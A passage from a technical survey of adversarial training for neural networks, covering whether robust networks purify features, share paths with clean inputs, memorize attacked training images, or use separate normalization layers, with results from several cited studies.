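Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the ordinarily trained network classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly but almost no attacked inputs, even with unlimited training data. The successful perturbation doesn't depend on the network, which explains why attacks transfer between networks in this model. Adversarial training then makes the network robust while changing its weights very little overall.

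The proof shows that a network trained with the fast gradient method, a one-step attack closely related to FGSM, resists every perturbation of the same length. In practice, single-step training can collapse, as the previous section described, so the theory leaves out whatever causes that failure in deep networks.

The proof also doesn't fully determine what the neurons look like after adversarial training. If the training attack is weak, the network can resist it while keeping some of its mixtures. Even with a strong attack, the proof implies only that the mixtures no longer affect the network's behaviour.

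To see whether real networks behave similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under each of the four attacks below. The table shows robust accuracy after adversarial training, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Perturbation budget | Starting from random weights | Starting from the ordinarily trained network |
|---|---|---|
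| 4/255 per pixel | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| 8/255 per pixel | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| Total length 0.5 | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| Total length 1 | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

Adversarial training therefore works equally well when it starts from features that ordinary training has already learned. This is necessary for the purification account, but it doesn't show that those features survive. For that, the researchers examined one layer at a time:

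1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs.
2. Freeze all layers before the chosen one, and reset the chosen layer and everything after it to random weights.
3. Train the reset layers on clean images.
4. Train the same layers adversarially until the network is as accurate as it was after the first step.

After the third step, the network had more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, although its frozen early layers came from a robust network. After the fourth step, it had more than 65% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li used cosine similarity to compare each neuron's weights before and after the fourth step. They report that most neurons stayed close to their earlier weights, giving a similarity of about 0.8 as an example. Similarity to the random starting weights was about 0.2 or less.

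A similarity of 0.8 allows a fairly large change, since two vectors that similar are 37 degrees apart and 36% of the second one's squared length is perpendicular to the first. The researchers also stopped the fourth step as soon as accuracy had recovered, because longer training could change individual neurons too much or make two of them swap places. The similarity they measured therefore depends partly on when they stopped.

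Their tests of the perturbations are perhaps more convincing. They rebuilt each perturbation from as few features of a robust network as possible. Perturbations against robust networks needed fewer features than those against ordinarily trained networks, and they looked more like real images. Both results fit the idea that adversarial training removes a weakness spread thinly over many features.

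### Measuring shared paths

In an ordinary ReLU network, the image determines both which gates open and what values pass through them. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) uses a design that separates these roles. A feature network uses the image to determine which gates open, and a value network uses those gates to make the prediction. The value network's input is always all ones, so an attack can change the prediction only by opening or closing gates.

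Rao and colleagues describe an image by the activity of every path $p$ from an input to the output:

$$\phi_p(x) = x_p \prod_{l=1}^{L} G_{l,p}(x)$$

Here $x_p$ is the input value where the path starts, and $G_{l,p}$ is close to 1 if the path's gate in layer $l$ is open and close to 0 if it is closed. A single closed gate therefore blocks the path. The path kernel measures how much two images overlap:

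$$\Psi(x, x') = \sum_p \phi_p(x)\,\phi_p(x')$$

In a fully connected network, the kernel equals the overlap of the two inputs multiplied by the number of gates both images open in each layer. For example, two images that share 40 open gates in each of four layers share 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, combinations of open gates. With 44 shared gates per layer, they share 3.7 million, so a 10% increase in shared gates raises the kernel by 46%.

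The researchers trained networks with four layers of 128 gates to distinguish two MNIST digits, then added up the kernel over pairs of images from different classes. The PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the totals as powers of 2:

| Digits | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
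|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| 1 and 7 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 25.0 |
| 0 and 6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| 3 and 9 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| 1 and 5 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| 2 and 9 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 24.6 |

After ordinary training, the attack raised the overlap between classes 3 and 8 nearly sixfold, from 2^24.6 to 2^27.1. After PGD training, it raised the overlap by only about 15%, from 2^24.8 to 2^25.0. If the change were spread evenly over the four layers, the attack would increase the number of shared gates in each layer by about 54% after ordinary training and 4% after PGD training.

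For two pairs of digits, 1 and 5 and also 2 and 9, the attack instead raised the overlap less after ordinary training than after PGD training. In the ordinary network, the attack seems to have made the digits in each pair swap paths almost completely, so that attacked 1s used the paths of 5s and the reverse. Such a swap would not raise the overlap between the two digits. For 1 and 5, attacked images had an overlap of 2^27.2 with clean images of the other digit but only 2^20.7 with clean images of their own, while two clean images of the same digit had an overlap of 2^27.5. The figures for 2 and 9 follow the same pattern.

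These exceptions are some of the clearest evidence that an attack can use the network's normal route for the other class. PGD training largely prevented this. In all six PGD-trained networks, attacked digits overlapped more with clean images of their own class than with those of the other class.

Rao and colleagues conclude that PGD training creates diverse, non-overlapping subnetworks for different classes. Their digit results don't support this for clean images, because the classes overlapped more after PGD training than after ordinary training in all six pairs. PGD training did change how much the attack could add to that overlap.

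Even this advantage is inconsistent on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. In three of six class pairs, the attack raised the overlap by a larger factor after PGD training. For trousers and ankle boots, it rose from 2^22.8 to 2^28.6, yet the network still classified 93.9% of attacked images correctly. Predictions can therefore be robust even when an attack greatly changes the shared paths.

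A convolutional version for all ten digits gave similarly mixed results. Rao and colleagues compared how often each gate was open for two classes, on a scale where 100% means equally often. Under attack, the overlap between 0 and 1 rose from 59.7% to 78.1% in the ordinary network and from 66.2% to 70.2% in the PGD-trained one. They report that attacks raised the overlap for every pair, but their table shows that the overlap between 3 and 8 in the ordinary network fell from 81.4% to 75.7%.

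When it has to distinguish all ten digits, the fully connected design also loses clean accuracy, from 97.7% after ordinary training to 66.4% after PGD training. Some of the differences in its gates may simply reflect a poor fit to the data. The convolutional version kept 97.5% clean accuracy, so this objection applies less to it.

Because the feature network contains no ReLUs, each gate switches at a flat boundary in the space of possible images. PGD training moved these boundaries farther from the data, so attacks flipped fewer gates. In the study's one intervention, the researchers switched off the gates with the most distant boundaries in the PGD-trained networks, and both clean and robust accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that the gates responsible for robustness also help classify clean images. But robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy under a newly run attack, so some of the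 drop in robust accuracy may follow automatically from the drop in clean accuracy.

### Attacks on a known algorithm

Attacks are easier to analyse in small networks trained on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, because researchers understand the algorithm these networks learn. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. A network can represent each number $a$ as an angle, 30° × $a$, and add the angles. The numbers 7 and 8 become 210° and 240°, which add up to 450°. This is a full turn past 90°, the angle for 3.

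The network can repeat this calculation at several Fourier frequencies. At frequency 5, each step on the clock turns the angle by 150° instead of 30°. The numbers 7 and 8 then become 330° and 120°, and their sum is again 90°, the angle for 3 at this frequency. Each frequency provides a partly independent check on the answer.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) divides perturbations of the network's internal number representations into those that shift the angles and those that change the strength of a frequency. The researchers predicted that efficient attacks would target the frequencies the network uses for ordinary addition, and PGD perturbations did concentrate on them. Attacks restricted to those frequencies were about as effective as unrestricted PGD. Attacks also transferred better between networks that used similar frequencies.

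This is strong evidence against a separate adversarial pathway in these networks, since the attacks act on the same features that produce correct answers. However, the task is very different from image classification. These networks have few, regular features, and a network with thousands of rarely used features might be open to other kinds of attack.

Adversarial training made the networks more robust by broadening the range of frequencies they used, probably because an attacker must then disturb more frequencies with the same budget. This result doesn't fit the purification account very well, because the networks add features instead of only cleaning the ones they have. Bereska and colleagues also found that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features in image classifiers. But the networks also use the added frequencies for addition on clean inputs, so these frequencies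 aren't a separate pathway for attacked inputs.

### Circuit size and the choice of threshold

If adversarial training only cleaned up existing features, the parts of the network that produce a given behaviour might become easier to isolate. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary".

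Elimadi continued training the model on the same text with and without ten-step attacks on the vectors that represent its input tokens. Both versions completed more than 99% of the sentences correctly. An attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the version trained without attacks, but by only 0.36 in the version trained with them.

The circuit for a task is a set of connections that can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by their estimated importance and kept the top $k$. The other connections received their values from a sentence with the names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is the same kind of ratio as Rathi and Yu's patch effect, applied to the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It is 0 if this difference is the same as for the swapped sentence and 1 if the circuit fully restores its original value. The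 table shows the smallest tested circuit that reached each level:

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the performance threshold. In the standard model, a few hundred connections account for most of the performance, but the rest depends on thousands of weak ones. The robust model is below 70% with 512 connections and above 90% with 1,000. Elimadi requires at least 85% for a circuit, and by that definition the robust model's circuit is never larger. For a rough account of the behaviour, however, the standard model would be simpler.

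The advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and in another pair trained on different text. The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes. For example, the standard model may need far fewer than 16,000 connections to reach 95%, though it needs more than the next smaller size tested.

The loss of many weak contributions resembles the removal of dense mixtures, but the experiment didn't test whether those contributions made the standard model vulnerable. It measured circuits only on clean sentences, so a route used only by attacked inputs wouldn't appear in them. The result comes from one small language model and one task on which the two versions performed equally well, so it may not apply to image classifiers.

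### Clean and attacked images inside a robust network

A direct way to look for a division is to compare how a robust network represents an image before and after an attack. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, did this with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are a layer's centred activations for the clean and attacked versions of the same images, then

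$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same structure, even if one is a rotated or rescaled version of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The researchers trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD and a budget of 8/255, and ResNet-50 networks on two subsets of ImageNet with 4/255. In ordinary networks, clean and attacked activations were similar in the early layers, up to the first third of the network for the ImageNet subsets, but the similarity fell to nearly zero by the final layer. In robust networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers. The researchers counted operations such as activation functions and normalisation as separate layers, so these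 ten may include only three or four convolutions.

The high similarity through most of the network is consistent with clean and attacked images sharing features. The divergence at the end is harder to interpret, because many attacks still succeeded and a successful attack must change the final layers' activations. The robust Wide ResNet classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones. Measuring similarity separately for successful and failed attacks would show whether the divergence appears even when the prediction stays correct.

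CKA can also miss a small separate component. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1. If an attack leaves activity along the first direction unchanged but replaces activity along the second with something unrelated, CKA is still 0.9999. Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that CKA can be insensitive to removing components that matter for accuracy, but argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons. This insensitivity does matter when testing whether a small part of the network treats attacked images differently.

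Another of their results is a problem for the purification account. Robust and ordinary networks had very different activations on clean images at every depth. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the mixtures hardly respond to clean images, so removing them should leave clean activations almost unchanged. Neuron order can't explain the low similarity, because CKA doesn't depend on it. Deep networks trained adversarially from the start apparently learn substantially different features, not just cleaner versions of the usual ones.

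### Room for a partial split

None of these results rules out a partial split, in which clean and attacked images share most components but a small group matters mainly for attacked ones. Even the theorem about purification allows it, because the theorem limits the total change in the weights across all neurons, not the change in each one. If 100 of 10,000 neurons with equally large weight vectors learned something entirely new, the total squared change would be about 2% of the total squared weights.

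The path overlaps are evidence against a large common route for attacked digits. If attacks opened the same extra paths in every image, attacked images of the same class should overlap more than clean ones. In all six PGD-trained digit networks, they overlapped less. But in the three Fashion-MNIST pairs where the overlap between classes rose most after PGD training, the overlap within classes also rose. This could mean that attacks open a common set of paths in many images, or just that they open more gates of every kind.

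Network size may matter too. Cianfarani and colleagues found that wider robust networks separated clean and attacked activations more, and suggest that these networks have enough capacity to represent the two kinds of input differently. A small network might therefore lack a split that a larger one with the same training has.

Rao and colleagues searched gated networks for gates that were open in more than 90% of a class's attacked images but in 90% or fewer of its clean ones. They then generated images that would open those gates. In the PGD-trained convolutional network, these images looked like frames and resembled no class, whereas images generated for gates that passed the 90% cut-off in both conditions still partly resembled the class. The first group is less distinct than it sounds, because a gate open in 91% of attacked images and 89% of clean ones would qualify. Researchers could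 switch off only the gates that are rarely open for clean images, then measure accuracy on clean images and a fixed set of attacked ones. This would show whether the network needs those gates to resist an attack.

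## Does adversarial training memorize attacked examples separately?

Adversarially trained networks can memorize how to classify attacked versions of their training images, and several results suggest that they partly do. That would help explain why they resist attacks much better on training images than on new ones. But nobody seems to have located a part of such a network that does this memorizing, or switched it off. Even if such a part exists, it would mainly distinguish training images from new ones, not attacked images from clean ones.

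### The robust generalization gap

Multi-step adversarial training often reaches almost perfect robust accuracy on the training images and far lower robust accuracy on new ones. The difference is the robust generalization gap, which *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines for an attack $A$ as

$$\mathrm{Gap}_A = \mathrm{RobAcc}^{A}_{\text{train}} - \mathrm{RobAcc}^{A}_{\text{test}}$$

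Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and six combinations of common measures against overfitting. The table shows the networks with the smallest and largest robust gaps:

| Network | Accuracy | Training images | New images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest robust gap | Clean | 99.5% | 84.3% | 15.2 |
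| Smallest robust gap | Robust | 97.3% | 49.2% | 48.1 |
| Largest robust gap | Clean | 99.7% | 77.5% | 22.2 |
| Largest robust gap | Robust | 99.7% | 37.5% | 62.2 |

The gap is still large in recent work. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained networks to match a robust "teacher" network's class probabilities on attacked images. Averaged over five versions of this method, the gap was 53.2 points with one teacher and 28.1 with another.

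Long training can also widen the gap, an effect known as robust overfitting. In a ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained with PGD, robust accuracy on new images peaked at 52.6% and ended at 44.9%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that the decline is smaller with a perturbation budget of 2/255 than with larger budgets. The decline is gradual, unlike the collapse in catastrophic overfitting.

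*Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several possible explanations for the gap besides memorization. For example, there is evidence that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple kinds of data.

### A clean classifier with local corrections

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a network that would show this pattern. It combines an ordinary classifier, which is accurate on clean images but easy to attack, with a memory of the area around each training image.

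Let $f_{\text{clean}}$ be the ordinary classifier, and let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the training images with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1. The combined classifier is

$$f_S(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x)\left(1 - \mathbb{1}[x \in B]\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, \mathbb{1}\left[\lVert x - x_i\rVert \le \varepsilon\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $B$ contains every image within the budget $\varepsilon$ of some training image. Inside $B$, the classifier gives the memorized label. Everywhere else, it gives the ordinary classifier's answer. If the areas around the training images don't overlap, the formula is equivalent to

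$$f_S(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(y_i - f_{\text{clean}}(x)\right) \mathbb{1}\left[\lVert x - x_i\rVert \le \varepsilon\right]$$

In this version, the sum consists of local corrections. Suppose a training image has the label +1 and an attack makes the ordinary classifier output −1. The correction is 1 − (−1) = 2, which brings the score back to +1. If the same attack succeeds on a new image with no training image nearby, the correction is 0 and the prediction remains wrong.

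If a researcher could switch off each part of this network, the results would be as follows, assuming that attacks on the ordinary classifier always succeed:

| Part switched off | New image, clean | New image, attacked | Training image, clean | Training image, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Local corrections | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Ordinary classifier | No prediction | No prediction | Right | Right |

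This is a double dissociation, but only between clean new images and attacked training images. New images have no separate adversarial route, because the ordinary classifier handles both clean and attacked versions. The memory also recognises clean training images, although it has nothing to correct in them.

### How large the network has to be

The theorem assumes that pixel values have fixed limits, as they do in any digital image, and that images of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise, one altered image could be within the attack budget $\varepsilon$ of two images from different classes, and no classifier could be right about both. Li and Li cite evidence that real image datasets meet the second condition.

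The theorem also assumes that a suitable $f_{\text{clean}}$ exists. The number of parameters (weights and biases) in $f_{\text{clean}}$ may grow only as fast as some fixed power of $D$, the number of values in an image. As $D$ grows, its clean error must approach zero, while its error under attack must not. The theorem therefore assumes good clean accuracy on new images and shows only that a network can add memorized robustness with moderately more parameters.

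Under these assumptions, a ReLU network can approximate $f_S$ with at most

$$\mathrm{poly}(D) + \tilde{O}(ND)$$

parameters. The first term is for the ordinary classifier. The second is for the memory, and $\tilde{O}$ means that it leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The product $ND$ arises because the network has to measure the distance from the input to each of $N$ training images, and each measurement involves $D$ values. Two ReLU units can then turn a distance $r$ into an approximate yes-or-no answer, for example with

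$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{r-\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{r-\varepsilon}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

This equals 1 up to a distance of $\varepsilon$ and falls to 0 at $\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small margin.

Resisting attacks on new images can require a far larger network. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions that meet all three assumptions, any ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$ to bring its robust error on new inputs below a certain constant. This is a worst case, and photographs may be much easier. But the result shows how training could favour memorization, since memorizing the training images may require a much smaller network than learning a rule that is robust everywhere.

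CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $D$ = 3,072 and $ND$ is about 154 million. This is the order of an upper bound for a two-class problem, and trained networks can use fewer parameters. A WideResNet-34-10 has only about 46 million in total, yet Li and Li trained one to 99.6% robust accuracy on the training images, so real networks evidently don't need to store a full copy of every image.

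### How training could lead to memorization

Training may not find such a network, even though one exists. Li and Li therefore analysed adversarial training on artificial data. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the true feature, a fixed pattern whose sign matches the label. The others contain random noise, like the uninformative background of a photograph.

The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network, and its loss combines clean and attacked inputs. The attack can change only the true feature. Its budget is slightly smaller than the feature's strength, so it can remove nearly all of the feature but can't reverse it. Training then goes through three phases:

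1. The filters align with the true feature until the network can use it to classify clean inputs.
2. This growth almost stops. Clean inputs no longer provide much reason to change the weights, and attacked inputs contain too little of the feature to strengthen it further.
3. The filters align with the noise in individual training inputs, which the attack leaves untouched, until the network classifies the attacked training inputs correctly.

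Li and Li prove that the clean error on new inputs and the robust error on training inputs both approach zero. The robust error on new inputs stays at about 50% or more, because the network was not trained on their noise and the attack has removed most of the true feature.

In this account, the network memorizes the background of each training input, not the perturbation, so the process differs from self-fitting. The clean version of a training input has the same background, so it triggers the same memory.

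Li and Li also simulated the process with 20 training inputs and ten filters. The network classified every training input correctly, with and without an attack. On new inputs, clean accuracy was 98.5% and robust accuracy was 17.5%. However, the attack budget equalled the strength of the true feature, so an attacker could erase that feature completely, and no classifier could have exceeded about 50% robust accuracy on new inputs. The perfect score on attacked training inputs is therefore better evidence of memorization than the low score on new ones.

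### Larger networks on real images

On CIFAR-10, Li and Li trained versions of WideResNet-34 that differed only in width, using PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Relative width | Robust accuracy on training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 79.8% |
| 5 | 97.4% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The robust generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images, remained large as the networks grew, then gradually shrank in the largest ones. On handwritten digits, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, small adversarially trained versions of LeNet-5 gave the same answer for every image, attacked or clean, although the same networks classified clean images accurately after ordinary training. Larger versions reached more than 99% robust accuracy on the training images.

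These results show that fitting attacked images takes more capacity than fitting clean ones, as the theorem suggests. But extra capacity can also help a network learn better shared features. The shrinking gap in the largest networks fits that explanation better, because memorizing the training images wouldn't help with new ones. Both could happen in the same network. Feature purification or some other change in shared features could protect new images, and memorization could further protect training images.

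### Fitting random labels

Training on random labels directly tests how much a network can memorize, because the labels are unrelated to the images. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a Wide ResNet adversarially with a budget of 8/255. Any robust accuracy above 10% on these labels must come from memorization.

The result depended on the training method. With PGD training, the network failed to learn the labels. With TRADES, an alternative form of adversarial training, it reached almost 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images. TRADES minimises

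$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked versions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Dong and colleagues trace the PGD-trained network's failure to learn random labels to unstable gradients. A slight shift in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so the gradient for the same image changes abruptly. The network's size wasn't the cause, since much larger networks also failed and PGD training did learn random labels when perturbations were limited to 1/255. It also succeeded at 8/255 when training started with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones.

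In the first 25 epochs of TRADES training, accuracy on clean images began to rise but robust accuracy did not. The network apparently memorized each clean image first and later learned to give the same answer for its attacked versions. This is more consistent with a single memory of each image that expands to include the attacked versions than with a separate memory for them, but learning curves alone can't show which explanation is right.

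The experiment shows that the network can memorize attacked images, but not that it does so when the labels are correct. With random labels, the network can only fit the training data by memorizing it. One of the TRADES networks had 99.6% robust accuracy on its random training labels, but only 9.8% clean accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy on new images with true labels. With correct training labels, the network can rely largely on shared features.

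### Which images a network memorizes

Dong and colleagues suspect that, with correct labels, the network mainly memorizes difficult images. Some images are so close to another class that their attacked versions should not have a confident label, but ordinary labels assign full confidence to every image. The same images tend to be difficult for different networks. When the researchers ranked all training images by their loss under attack in two independently trained networks, the rank correlation was 0.85, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 92% of image pairs.

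To reduce this memorization, they added a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to its own average predictions from earlier epochs. With the penalty, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell 1.0 point from its peak by the end of training, instead of 7.7. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes related research in which memorizing unusual images hardly improved robustness, and memorizing images that resemble the wrong class reduced it.

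Lee and Chung tried to identify the difficult images more precisely. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images when robust accuracy peaked. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, all 60 misclassified the same 1,559. The researchers call these images robustly unlearnable, but the difference shows that learnability depends on the network as well as the image.

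They then analysed patch data with two robust features, one that the network can learn and one that it can't represent. If every training input contains the learnable feature, the network memorizes no noise and its robust error on new inputs approaches zero. If even a few training inputs contain only the other feature, the network memorizes the noise of at least one of them. Its robust error on new inputs then stays at about 50% or more, even though the new inputs contain the learnable feature.

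This differs from Li and Li's result, in which the network memorizes noise even though every input contains the same learnable feature. The results probably differ because Li and Li's attack removes nearly all of the feature, while the attack in Lee and Chung's model leaves enough to learn from.

The two models also differ on attacks on new images. In Li and Li's construction, the local corrections do not affect these attacks. In Lee and Chung's model, an attacker can add to a new image a pattern that resembles the memorized noise, and the network's response to this pattern outweighs its response to the true feature. Switching off the memory should therefore leave robust accuracy on new images unchanged in the first model and improve it in the second.

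On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share increased, PGD training overfitted more and robust accuracy on new images fell. Learning from a suitable teacher largely prevented this. The best teachers were uncertain about the unlearnable images, so they didn't push the network to fit them with confidence:

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
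|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Drop from peak robust accuracy | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Robust generalization gap | 53.2 points | 28.1 points |

The two teachers also differ in other ways, so their uncertainty may not explain the whole improvement. But Lee and Chung found the same relationship across a wider range of teachers. A 28-point gap remained even when robust accuracy hardly declined, so preventing robust overfitting doesn't close it. Because these experiments changed the training images and the teacher, not the network's components, they don't show where any memory is stored.

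### Does a memory need its own components?

A single unit can classify clean images and memorize attacked ones at the same time. Suppose that each input contains a true feature of strength 1 and random noise of length 1, spread over 10,000 dimensions. With $w^\star$ for the direction of the true feature and $\xi_i$ for the noise of training input $i$, the unit has the weights

$$w = w^\star + 0.5 \sum_{i=1}^{100} y_i\, \xi_i$$

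In so many dimensions, the noise patterns of different inputs are almost at right angles to each other. Each training input therefore activates its own memory and barely touches the other 99. If an attack can only weaken the true feature, as in Li and Li's analysis, and reduces it to 0.01, the unit gives these approximate scores for inputs with the label +1:

| Input | True feature | Noise | Total |
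|---|---|---|---|
| New, clean | 1.00 | 0 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.05 |
| New, attacked | 0.01 | 0 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.05 |
| Training, clean | 1.00 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 1.50 ± 0.05 |
| Training, attacked | 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |

The unit classifies clean inputs and attacked training inputs correctly, but does little better than chance on attacked new inputs. Switching it off destroys both the true feature and the memory of the training inputs. The memory is separate from the feature only as a set of directions. Removing the directions of the 100 noise patterns would erase the memory and leave the true feature intact.

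Li and Li's training analysis doesn't determine whether the filters that learn the true feature also store the noise. In their simulation, ten filters memorized 20 inputs, so there can't have been a separate filter for each input.

Researchers have located memorization in networks trained without attacks. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. For each image, they then switched off the most important units or channels one at a time until the prediction changed. Mislabelled images often required switching off only about five units or channels, far fewer than correctly labelled ones.

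The units were spread across several layers, and the layers that mattered for mislabelled images also mattered for correctly labelled ones. When the researchers reset a single layer and retrained it on correctly labelled images alone, the network usually still gave the memorized wrong labels, so the other layers held enough information to reproduce them.

Maini and colleagues also forced a cleaner separation by keeping some units active for all images during training and reserving others for particular images. Switching off the reserved units after training reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and had only a minor effect on correctly labelled training images. But the training method created this division, so the result doesn't show that networks normally develop it.

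Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on an adversarially trained network. Such a test is harder with correct labels, because shared features and memory both support the right answer for an attacked training image. A small share of wrong labels would help distinguish them, because shared features wouldn't support the wrong answers. Dong and colleagues found that PGD training can fit partly random labels if the random share isn't too high, so researchers could apply Maini and colleagues' method to a network trained that way and check whether removing the memory affects attacked training images more than clean ones.

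## What happens when the network is given separate components?

Engineers can build separate components for clean and adversarial images into a network. The usual design shares the convolutions and duplicates only the normalization layers. One network can reach high clean accuracy with one set of normalization layers and high robust accuracy with the other. The duplicated part can be as small as 768 parameters in a network of 86 million, so it works more like a switch between two uses of shared features than like a pathway. The practical difficulty is that the system has to choose which component to use for each image, and an attacker can target that choice.

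### Two kinds of image in one batch

Batch normalization keeps a network's activations on a common scale. For each channel, the layer calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the current batch of training images and turns every activation $z$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The values $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the layer's statistics. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ like any other weights. At test time, the layer uses running averages of the statistics from training, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

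Suppose a channel's clean activations have a mean of 0, its adversarial activations have a mean of 1, both have a variance of 1, and the batch contains equal numbers of each. The batch mean is 0.5. The batch variance is 1.25, because each group's mean is 0.5 away from the batch mean, which adds 0.5² to the variance of 1 within each group. After normalization (before the scale and shift), the clean activations have a mean of −0.45, the adversarial ones have a mean of +0.45, and each group has a variance of 0.8. Normalizing each group with its own statistics would give both a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

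Mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch doesn't obviously harm the network, since the batch normalization layer still applies the same linear function to every image and later layers could adapt to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) even recommended such mixed batches for adversarial training with batch normalization on ImageNet.

### Shared filters, separate normalization

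Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that mixing made networks much less robust. They trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet using PGD with a budget of 16/255. Their explanation, the two-domain hypothesis, is that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so a single set of statistics fits neither. They therefore gave each kind of image its own batches and its own normalization layers but kept all the convolutions shared. At test time, they applied one set of normalization layers to every image. The attack in the table took 2,000 steps towards a random wrong class:

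| Training images | Normalization | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Batch | 78.9% | – |
| Adversarial | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | Batch, shared | – | 20.9% |
| Both | Batch, separate, using the clean set | 79.3% | – |
| Both | Batch, separate, using the adversarial set | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both | Group, shared | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Group normalization calculates its statistics separately for each image, so a mixed batch can't distort them. It performed well, which seemed to confirm that the mixed statistics had caused the problem.

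The shared filters evidently support both clean and robust accuracy, though not with the same normalization layers. Xie and Yuille also took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalization layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead retrained the normalization layers of a clean-trained network on adversarial images, robust accuracy was 0%. Adversarially trained filters can therefore work fairly well on clean images, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce the filters a network needs to resist attacks.

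Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used separate normalization to improve clean accuracy. Their method, AdvProp, sends adversarial images through auxiliary normalization layers during training and discards those layers afterwards. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was as follows:

| Network | Clean images only | Both kinds, shared normalization | Both kinds, AdvProp |
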